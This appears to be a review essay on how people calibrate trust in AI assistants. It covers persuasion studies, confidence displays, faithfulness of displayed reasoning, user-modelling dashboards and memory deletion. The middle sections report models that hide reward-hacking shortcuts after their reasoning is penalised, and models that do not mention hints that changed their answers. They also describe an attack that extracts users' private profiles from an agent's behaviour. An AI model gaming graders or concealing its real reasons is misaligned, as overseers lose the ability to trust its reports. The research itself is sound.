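### What conversation and flattery added

In the third experiment, 42% of students abandoned a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after only a hint. The assistant's record also affected whether students followed hints. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from an assistant that had always been right, compared with 6% for one that had always been wrong. People may therefore treat an assistant's record as a simple signal of whether to believe its next answer, and find that answer more persuasive when it comes in a conversation.

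Conversation also gave people a chance to notice bad arguments. People resisted false claims more than true ones only in conversation, and only when they already felt confident. Across all four experiments, someone who was 90% sure of their answer was about 17 percentage points less likely to accept a false claim than a true one, compared with about one point for someone who was 50% sure.

Jones and colleagues also used an AI model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. The odds that a participant switched were about 2.5 times as high when the assistant's first message flattered them. The experiments did not assign flattery at random, so it may partly have been a response to people who were already giving way. Flattery is unlikely to explain most of the persuasion, because GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations in the fourth experiment, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5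 on the same questions. The experiments did not test an assistant with a memory, which could tailor its praise to the user.

### Would people be more careful with money at stake?

Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, which may have made them easier to persuade. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that payment would help a little. When people could earn money for accuracy, they answered "I don't know" 39% of the time without advice and 7% with AI advice. With no money at stake, the figures were 35% and 1%.

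*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (November 2026) found much less influence. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, some after discussing it with ChatGPT and others after discussing it with another person. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. The difference from Jones and colleagues' results could be due to the real money or to the question, which had no correct answer and concerned the participants' own values.

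Other features of Jones and colleagues' experiments limit how far the rates apply elsewhere. Each experiment was a single short session, most participants were students at one American university, and the adviser argued for wrong answers on purpose. Real assistants are mostly wrong by accident, and their errors may be easier or harder to spot than deliberate ones.

### Outcome feedback and track records

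The third experiment is good evidence for telling people promptly how an assistant's advice turned out. An agent's software could do this automatically for some tasks, such as by reporting that an airline had rejected a booking or that a customer had reversed a change. But many outcomes arrive too late or have too many causes to be useful feedback. For example, a rejected job application is weak evidence that the AI's advice on the covering letter was bad.

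A company could instead have someone check a random sample of finished jobs and show the results to the agent's user. This would take staff time, but it would also find defects that nobody had reported.

Feedback has a less obvious drawback when the assistant is good. In the third experiment, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded 67% of students who had seen feedback to abandon a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not. Similarly, in research on rare targets, people who keep learning that nothing was wrong become less willing to report a problem.

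A track record broken down by type of task might reduce this danger. Schemmer and colleagues explain that judging an assistant's answers case by case helps only when its mistakes follow a pattern that the user can learn. If the mistakes are random and undetectable, the best policy is to follow the assistant always or never, depending on whether it is more accurate than the user.

People seem to respond to an assistant's track record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of a model's advice more than its stated confidence did. This supports showing a track record, but the main support for dividing it by task is Lee and See's argument that trust should be specific.

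Dividing the record by job type also leaves little data for each type. If an agent has done 200 checked jobs of 20 types, each type has ten on average. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 98%. An update to the underlying model may make even that small record out of date.

### Stated confidence

An assistant can state its confidence before it has a track record, but people don't agree on what the number means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

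Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions carried a label such as "high confidence", a percentage or a list of sources. These had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Participants rated a conversation they had not taken part in, so the experiment measured trust rather than reliance.

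In studies that measured reliance, confidence displays often changed how much people relied on the AI without making that reliance more appropriate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions. The cases the AI was unsure about were also hard for people. The paper also reports that hedged wording made people accept less advice without making them more accurate.

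Some uncertainty displays have worse side effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual fragments of text made people agree with the AI more. Marking it on the relations within an answer made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the display instead of outside evidence. A confidence figure probably works best as a prompt to check particular items, if the user has some way to check them.

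### Asking for the user's answer first

Having users commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a form of deliberate friction. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such friction reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in single decisions. But three designs of this kind failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

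In Jones and colleagues' study, every participant recorded an answer and a confidence rating before talking to the adviser, but many still gave up correct answers that they had felt sure of. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people who made their own estimate in a pathology task then moved, on average, about halfway towards the AI's figure, whether or not it was better than theirs. They moved further under time pressure.

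The benefit of working without AI first seems to depend on having enough time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. With 30 minutes, people who started without AI wrote better essays than those who had it from the beginning. With 10 minutes, early access to AI helped instead.

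A recruiter with 300 applications to clear by Friday is closer to the ten-minute group. Asking her to score every applicant before seeing the agent's score would remove most of the reason for using the agent, and might make her decisions worse. She could instead score a small random sample first, which would also show where she and the agent disagree. This takes less time, but it directly protects only the applicants in the sample.

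### Is calibrated trust the right goal?

All these designs assume that users should match their trust to the system's reliability. In their October paper, Benk and Sokol object to calibrating trust outside well-defined problems, and they base their argument on decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as Jones and colleagues' two-choice questions, the options and their possible consequences are known, and the probabilities are at least knowable. In a large world, such as a decision about whether to change careers, some of the options, consequences or goals are unknown and may be unknowable.

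Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust also requires a fixed standard for judging advice. A conversation with an AI system may change what the user wants, and therefore change that standard. Someone who asks for the best-paid job but ends up caring more about free time can't easily say whether the original recommendation was correct.

Benk and Sokol also point out that following advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. In their example, a hiker at a foggy fork in the trail could wait for the fog to clear, turn back or call someone more experienced. A measure that records only whether she accepted the recommended path leaves out these other options. They want AI systems to also help people choose how to decide and work out their goals.

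One reply is that researchers should keep calibration as a goal but improve the mathematics behind it. Guo and colleagues (2024) used statistical decision theory to compare people's choices with those of an ideally rational person who has the same information. Hullman and colleagues (2025) argue that many experiments do not fully define the decision problem. On this view, without a stated goal and pay-off, a researcher can describe what participants did but has no rigorous basis for calling it a mistake.

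Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once someone has settled the goals and possible outcomes, which is the hard part of a large-world decision. They propose judging instead whether the person framed the problem well and chose a sensible way to decide. They admit that this is difficult, and that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after she injured her head.

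Even if Benk and Sokol are right about that, calibration still matters in large-world decisions, because these usually depend on facts that someone can check. There may be no correct answer to whether a person should move to Lisbon, but wrong rent figures can still badly mislead her. An assistant could give sources and a track record for its rent figures, and ask what she hopes to gain from moving before it recommends anything. Benk and Sokol only outline how an assistant might ask about a person's goals, and have not tested whether this leads to better decisions.

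## What an AI model's displayed reasoning tells its user

A track record takes time to build, but many assistants offer an explanation with every answer. While the user waits, a panel with a heading such as "Thinking" fills with sentences about the options the assistant is considering. These sentences can leave out whatever decided the answer, even though users naturally read them as an account of how the assistant reached it.

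Assistants that show their reasoning run on reasoning models, which companies train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It often helps the model reach its answer, because everything the model has written so far feeds into the next fragment. A model that writes down a subtotal, for example, can use it on the next line. But the calculation behind each fragment is far larger than the fragment, and the text can leave out some of what influenced the answer.

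Users also rarely see the original text, because most large assistants display a summary instead. The summary may turn "her boss seems to prefer Berlin, so I'll go with Berlin" into "Comparing office locations".

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it would convince a sensible reader, and faithful if it names the factors that actually drove the answer.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant which of two insurance policies to buy, and mentions that her brother-in-law strongly recommends policy B. The assistant also recommends B. Its displayed reasoning is that B has the lower excess and better cover for lost luggage, both of which are true.

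She then repeats the question in fresh conversations, 20 times with the remark about her brother-in-law and 20 times without it. The assistant recommends B 17 times with the remark and 6 times without, so about 11 of the 17 recommendations seem to depend on it. If none of the explanations mentions him, they are plausible but mostly unfaithful.

She could not have discovered this by reading any one explanation more carefully, because everything in each one was correct. The discovery also doesn't prove that B is the wrong policy. A faithful explanation might have been "I leaned towards B because your brother-in-law likes it". That would have been less impressive, but it would have shown her how little the recommendation added to what she had already heard at dinner.

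### The penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, that accidentally made a model's reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why the company does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

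In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. Models often find shortcuts that earn high scores without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a coding task has three automatic tests, the model can write a program that just returns the three expected answers. Companies penalise such shortcuts when they detect them.

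In Google's run, the penalty also applied to the written reasoning. Suppose the model writes "the tests only check three values, so I'll return those" and loses points. It could avoid the penalty by solving the task properly, or by writing the same program and describing it as an efficient lookup table. Both changes raise the score, so training can reinforce either one.

Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

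These figures measure different things. If the 26% rise means 26% more shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while its use of suspicious words fell by 61%. Perhaps it still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but more briefly or in blander words. Anyone who judged the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that it had improved a lot, when its behaviour had got worse.

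Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But this is only one small run and one comparison, so the same mistake could have a weaker or stronger effect in a larger model.

The argument for not training a model's displayed reasoning to look better is that the reasoning is more useful as evidence. A developer who reads about a shortcut there can fix the test that allowed it. If training removes the mention of the shortcut but not the shortcut itself, the developer loses that evidence. This matters for finished products too, since Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

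Ordinary users face a related problem even when a company follows this rule. Companies still train the final answer to please people, and users mostly see that answer and a summary.

### Tests with planted hints

Researchers measure faithfulness with a more controlled version of the insurance test. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

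In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models' displayed reasoning mentioned hints that had changed their answers. It used six kinds of hint, including a remark suggesting an answer and a supposedly leaked solution. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Anthropic also trained models in a setting where exploiting a hint earned a higher score. The models learned to exploit the hint but mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

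Those models are now old. In March 2026 Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

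So users can't learn one rate of faithfulness and apply it to every assistant. The rate also depends on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints in which the user suggested an answer, a situation close to the brother-in-law's case, and 35.5% of hints that encouraged consistency with an earlier answer. Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

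The percentages depend on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that flattered the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. A five-point gap between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large for the choice of method to explain. The 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so newer assistants may do better or worse.

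*Lie to Me* also compares the reasoning with the final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the difference in more detail. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so a keyword is more likely to appear in it, and a text can contain the keyword without naming the hint as a reason. Still, a user who reads only the answer probably misses a lot that the model wrote in its reasoning.

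In other experiments, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the deleted steps can't have mattered much. According to Young, the results for Claude models varied widely between tasks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers instead read the models' internal numbers while the models wrote. Some models had settled on an answer early, then written more paragraphs that looked like deliberation.

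### Explaining a skin-cancer classifier to the public

Even when a model's displayed reasoning is faithful, a user can draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary people judge an AI system more accurately after learning how its predictions work and where they fail. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The system was an image classifier that estimates whether a mole is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It writes no reasoning, so participants saw explanations in numbers and pictures.

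The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 418 adults to represent the British population. Each person judged 15 cases. The screen showed a photograph of the mole, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, and a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the classifier's training images. A coloured map marked the parts of the image that had most influenced the prediction.

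Before starting, participants received one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the classifier was confident
- two examples in which it was unsure
- one example of each
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction

For each case, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The most accurate tenth could win £1.50. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the classifier's performance.

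The examples alone made little difference, whether they showed the classifier at its best or its worst. The introduction with the demonstration did somewhat better. People who received it differed reliably in calibration from the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The introductions had no reliable effect on answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the analysis allowed for people's prior attitudes.

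Ventura and colleagues call their hypothesis about limitations partly confirmed, which seems fair. The introductions explained only about 3% of the variation in how well people's case-by-case ratings matched the system's performance. The group that saw one example of each kind did not differ reliably from the group that also saw the demonstration, so the demonstration may not have caused the effect.

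Which 15 cases a person saw explained much more, about 31% of the variation for trust and 33% for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience of the system's work matters more than advance information. But the choice of cases could have this effect even if people ignored the quality of the predictions. If everyone rated every prediction at 70, people whose cases included 11 correct predictions out of 15 (73%) would look well calibrated, and people with 8 out of 15 (53%) would look badly calibrated. The actual ratings did average about 70, and the choice of cases explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves. People apparently responded to the quality of the predictions, but only a little.

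The study found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence about whether experience improves calibration in general, because the researchers could not fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time. Participants also never found out which predictions were right, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without that feedback failed to learn too.

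Everyone saw the same scores and coloured map, so the study tested the effect of the introductions rather than of the explanations on the screen. It also recorded opinions instead of decisions. The three ratings for each case were closely correlated, which suggests that people did not distinguish trusting a prediction from thinking it accurate.

### Do partial explanations expose errors or sell answers?

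Young attributes to Baker and colleagues the view that a model's displayed reasoning can be incomplete and still useful. Baker and colleagues distinguish a strict requirement, that the text mirrors the model's internal calculation, from a weaker one, that it tends to reveal the behaviour an overseer cares about. Reasoning that sometimes fails to reveal this behaviour is still worth having if people know that it sometimes fails.

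Suppose 10 answers in 100 rest on an influence the user would object to, and the reasoning never mentions such an influence when it isn't there. For a user who can't see the reasoning, the chance that a given answer has this problem is 10%. If the reasoning mentions no such influence, the chance falls by an amount that depends on how often it reveals them when they are present.

| Share of influences mentioned | Where the figure comes from | Chance of a problem when the reasoning looks clean |
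|---|---|---|
| 89.9% | Best model in Young's tests | 1.1% |
| 63.6% | End of Google's training run | 3.9% |
| 39.7% | Worst model in Young's tests | 6.3% |
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 | 7.7% |

Clean reasoning provides real reassurance in the first row but almost none in the last. A model's description of taking a shortcut is useful in every row, because it usually gives the reader something specific to look into. But the user of a commercial assistant doesn't know which row applies to her, and she is probably reading a summary of the reasoning.

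The opposing view is that explanations mostly persuade. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations raised trust without reliably improving decisions. The persuasive conversations in Jones and colleagues' experiments also suggest this, as do the poor plain-English explanations of code that misled programmers.

Those results suggest that a fluent argument for an answer is persuasive in itself, although neither experiment isolated the effect of length or polish. Length is a poor sign of care, and longer reasoning may even be less careful. In Anthropic's tests, reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. Young also cites research in which accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then fell.

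Besides persuading people, explanations can help them make better use of an AI's advice, as highlighted words did in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. This probably depends on whether the explanation contains anything the reader can check. A reader can check "The conference starts on 14 May" against the organiser's email, even if the rest of the reasoning is unfaithful. A statement like "I weighed the options carefully" can only reassure the reader, because it contains nothing they can check.

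This supports using displayed reasoning to find places where the answer might be wrong. An odd assumption in the reasoning deserves attention, but users tend to give far too much weight to not finding one.

Future models may also display less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". In general, this technique repeats part of the network's calculation before each fragment of text, so more of the calculation happens without being written out. The report predates the current version of Astra and includes no measure of how readable Astra's reasoning is.

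### What an interface can show instead

For many questions, the user only needs to know whether the answer is right, not the model's actual reasons for giving it. A link to the clause about lost luggage lets her check the claim whatever led the assistant to make it. The link should open the exact passage, because a link to a 40-page policy document looks like evidence but saves her little work. Citations only support what the answer includes, so every citation for policy B could be accurate even if the assistant has overlooked a better clause in policy A.

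For calculations, a model can give a more faithful explanation. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method in which a model translates a question into a short program and a computer runs it to get the answer. The program is a faithful explanation because running it produced the answer. The user can change an input, such as a ticket price, and run it again. The translation can still be wrong, for example if the model guessed the ticket price, and the method only works for questions that can be written as programs.

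When users need to know why an agent reached a result, the interface could let them rerun the task with one detail changed. A recruiter who suspects that an agent marks people down for career gaps would learn more from such a test than from asking the agent. She could fill the gap in a copy of the CV and have the agent score both versions several times in fresh sessions. If the average rises from 58 to 71, the gap matters, whatever explanation the agent gives. This tests only one detail for one applicant, so she would need to repeat it on a range of CVs before generalising about the agent.

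The easiest change is to label the source of each statement. Many products mix statements recorded by the software with statements written by the model in the same panel. Suppose the software's log shows that the assistant opened all of policy B's terms but only the price page for policy A, while the model's summary reads "Compared the full terms of both policies". If both appear in the same grey type, the user has no reason to notice the conflict. An interface could put them in separate columns, headed "Recorded by the software" and "Written by the model", and mark any claim in the second column that has no matching entry in the first.

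The program that carries out the actions has to fill in the first column, because a log that the model fills in is just more model output. Even the program's log can show that the assistant opened a page, but not that the page influenced the answer. None of the experiments described here has tested whether such labels help people catch more errors, and the green ticks in Microsoft's study suggest that users may take any tidy mark as a sign that someone has checked.

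## Showing people what a chatbot has inferred about them

The reasoning an assistant displays can leave out its guesses about the user. A woman who asks what salary to request in an interview doesn't know whether the assistant took her for a school leaver or a senior manager. TalkTuner, a 2024 research prototype, displayed some of these guesses and let users change them. Its language model is now long out of date, but its method is easy to follow.

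### How TalkTuner worked

Chen, Wu and colleagues described the prototype in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It showed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside an ordinary chat window, and the estimates changed as the conversation went on. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), even "Hi, how are you?" might move the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to older adult.

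The estimates came from the model's internal activity. A language model works in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a fact about the user from one of these lists.

1. Two AI models played users with known attributes, such as a teenager or an older adult, in thousands of conversations.
2. The researchers fed these conversations to the model and recorded the lists of numbers it produced.
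3. For each category, such as "wealthy", training chose a weight for every number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results then gave a high total for wealthy users and a low total for others.
4. In a live chat, the probe calculated the same total and converted it into a percentage.

A real list has thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses three. Suppose the list is (2, −1, 3) and the weights for "wealthy" are (0.5, 1, 0.5). The total is 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5. The usual formula for turning a total *t* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), gives 82%, so the panel shows that the user is probably wealthy.

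If the user changes this to "not wealthy", the software alters the list. Subtracting twice the weights gives (1, −3, 2), which has a total of −1.5 and a probability of 18%. The later layers then calculate from the altered list, so the answer may change. One participant in the user study asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set socioeconomic status to low. The model shortened the trip to eight days without mentioning the change.

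TalkTuner used separate probes to display what the model had inferred about the user and to alter its answers. For the display, reading probes used the model's activity after a prompt that asked it about the user. To alter an answer, TalkTuner used the weights of control probes, which used the activity at the end of the user's own message.

### How much the wording alone gives away

The reading probes picked the right category 94% to 98% of the time, and the control probes 91% to 96%. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) compared these figures with the accuracy of a classifier that had no access to the language model and used only the words and letter sequences in the same conversations.

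| Attribute | Commonest category | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The AI role-players had written their messages to reflect the attribute. If a message mentions grandchildren, a probe can detect that clue in the model's activity whether or not the model uses it to estimate the user's age. Garg concludes that the probe accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. The changed answers are better evidence, because they show that these numbers can affect the advice. But they don't show how much the numbers affect ordinary answers, since a large enough change to them might alter an answer they don't normally influence.

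Real people are also harder to classify. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from people who had reported their own demographic details. Probes on two fairly small models mostly beat guessing, but not by much. When asked directly for these details, Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did better than always naming the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

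They then added requests for advice to the end of the conversations. The largest reliable difference in average recommended salary between demographic groups was $571, but recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation, such as job hunting or travel, predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. A panel that accurately shows age and gender could therefore still leave out most of the reason for a salary recommendation.

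### What TalkTuner's users did and felt

In the user study, nineteen people made everyday requests, such as asking for a travel itinerary, using a plain chat window, a panel that only displayed the estimates, and a panel that let them change the estimates. After six turns, 78% of the estimates were right, well below the probes' accuracy on role-played users. The estimates were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Both figures are below 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns, and with so few people the gap between men and women could be due to chance.

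Participants liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. Some were uncomfortable that the model made such estimates at all, and the panel raised privacy concerns.

Later work has taken other approaches. *Neural Transparency* (2025) notes that probes need a lot of data and training, and favours a way of finding personality traits in a model's activity that needs less of both. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) shows users a picture of the chatbot rather than of themselves. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), researchers gave a model remarks such as one about lifting heavy weights at the gym, then made it fill in a biographical box about the user. The model had to state its guesses about details such as gender and occupation, which let the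 researchers trace the neurons behind them.

### What a person said, what a system inferred and what its behaviour implies

Suppose a woman asks a shopping assistant for a cool bag to carry medicine on a flight, and later for seamless socks and low-sugar snacks. The assistant's memory may store what she said, such as "wants a cool bag for medicine". It may also store an inference, such as "probably has diabetes". Or it may contain no such inference, and her condition may be implicit only in the assistant's behaviour, for example if it keeps suggesting rooms with a fridge when she asks for a hotel.

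If she deletes the note about the cool bag, the inference can stay in her profile, and if she deletes that too, the assistant may infer it again from the socks and the snacks. An implicit estimate may have no entry to delete. TalkTuner's model, for example, recalculated its estimates from the conversation every time.

Copies also make it harder to delete what a chatbot has stored. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to forget a message containing her door code, but the code also appears in the agent's summary of the day and in her profile. In the paper's experiments, a small model that wrote an agent's memory copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into derived records. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chats, files and data in connected apps separately.

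In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, then referred to it in a later answer because the chat history still contained it. Ohrimenko proposes software that records which earlier messages were in the model's input when it wrote each reply, so that deleting a message also deletes every reply that could have drawn on it. In a test with short facts, a model with an ordinary memory still answered 98.5% of questions about facts it had been told to forget, compared with 2.5% when it used the new software.

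That method follows the assistant's replies, but it can miss clues in the user's other messages. Someone who deletes "I live in Paris" may leave a remark about running beside the Seine. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 456 invented secrets, each placed in one to three months of conversation. No other single message revealed a secret, but several together did. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner record might name the owner's spouse.

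The researchers deleted the message that stated each secret and everything the system had derived from it. In one memory design, the share of secrets the assistant could answer questions about fell from 91–95% to 57–60%, depending on the model. But when the researchers gave the same models the related records that survived, the models recovered 85–99% of the secrets across all the designs. When a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39–76% of the secrets were still recoverable.

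Zhang and colleagues planted the clues, so real secrets may leave fewer. Even so, a user who checks a deletion by asking the assistant about the secret could easily conclude that it is gone when it isn't.

### Recovering a hidden user model from ordinary choices

An outsider may be able to learn what an agent's user model contains without seeing any stored record. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for doing this, called UMPeek. The attacker is someone the agent is supposed to deal with, such as a colleague or a service provider, and sends it only ordinary requests.

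Suppose the attacker asks the agent to recommend a restaurant, without mentioning diet, and the agent suggests vegetarian places. UMPeek treats "the user is vegetarian" as a hypothesis and repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs. It then changes the task, for instance to arranging catering, again without mentioning diet. Vegetarian catering supports the hypothesis, and a meat-heavy menu counts against it. If the attacker had asked for meat, though, such a menu would reveal nothing about the user. UMPeek keeps only claims that have enough support and no contradictions.

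Li and colleagues scored the results using F1. If *P* is the share of the attacker's claims that are right and *R* is the share of the hidden information that those claims cover, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Across four sets of test tasks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619, while the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. On a smaller sample, UMPeek scored 0.651 when it adapted its questions, but only 0.281 when it asked about the same number in a fixed order.

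The researchers also tested memory services from Google, Amazon and the company Mem0, allowing three requests for each target. UMPeek recovered half of the target facts, and half of its claims were right. One rival method recovered nearly as many facts (45%), but only 11% of its claims were right. The tests used invented users and only 20 facts per service, and the researchers had first confirmed that the service had kept each fact. The results therefore don't show how much these services would reveal about a typical customer.

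The most effective defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without personalisation, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It cut the average score to 0.187, but also made the agent worse at its tasks. This trade-off is hard to avoid. A room with a fridge suits the woman because of her condition, so choosing one reveals that condition.

People might be able to check their own agents the same way. After deleting a profile entry, the woman could ask for hotels in several fresh chats and see whether the fridges keep appearing. Nobody has studied whether ordinary users could do this reliably.

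### Which inferences people find acceptable

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what an AI model could infer from their own chats. Their software extracted factual statements from each person's exported history and drew inferences from them, giving each inference a confidence score and links to the original messages. Each participant chose six inferences to rate, and the software normally added six more that it classified as especially sensitive, for 215 in all.

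People were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they considered 77% of the inferences accurate. But 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. When one woman saw an inference that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Comfort was higher, averaging 3.2, for inferences that were intrusive but expected.

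Participants rated 23 of the 166 accurate inferences as not useful for the system to know, such as a detail about family life in an account that someone used mainly for work. Other inferences were wrong. The software took details from a job advertisement that one participant had pasted in and treated them as facts about that person. It also inferred a lasting habit from another participant's single request.

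Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its answers, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants were most protective of inferences about their relationships and least protective of those about their interests.

They wanted to be able to correct a mistake by replying to it, as in "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time." They also wanted to keep an inference but restrict its use, let it expire when a task was over, and approve any sharing with other companies. Most consumer products offer a general opt-out, which does none of these things.

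The study had only 18 participants, mostly young and very familiar with AI. The inferences they saw came from the researchers' software and may differ from anything ChatGPT had stored or used.

### A health condition inferred from shopping questions

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, helps explain why people can welcome an inference in one setting and be alarmed by it in another. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, which criticises the theory, describes it as a dominant theory, if not the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

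Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* lists the five parameters the theory uses to describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). The woman with the cool bag is the subject of all three flows below.

| | Her request for a cool bag | Reuse for hotel suggestions | Sale to a travel insurer |
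|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The company's shopping assistant | The company |
| Recipient | The shopping assistant | The same company's travel assistant | The insurer |
| Type of information | A shopping need | A probable health condition | A probable health condition |
| Transmission principle | She shares it to find a product | The company reuses it without asking | The company sells it without telling her |

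A customer's request to a shop follows the ordinary norms of shopping, but selling guesses about her health to an insurer that could raise her premium plainly breaks those norms, because she doesn't expect the shop to pass such guesses on. The sale would break them even if each of her questions were harmless on its own and the company had collected them all lawfully.

Reusing the inference for hotel suggestions is the hard case. The information never leaves the company, and she may be glad of the fridge. But the information has changed from a shopping need to a health condition, and she agreed only to the first. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original information are enough for what someone infers from it. Here they seem inadequate, because most people treat their health as more private than their shopping lists.

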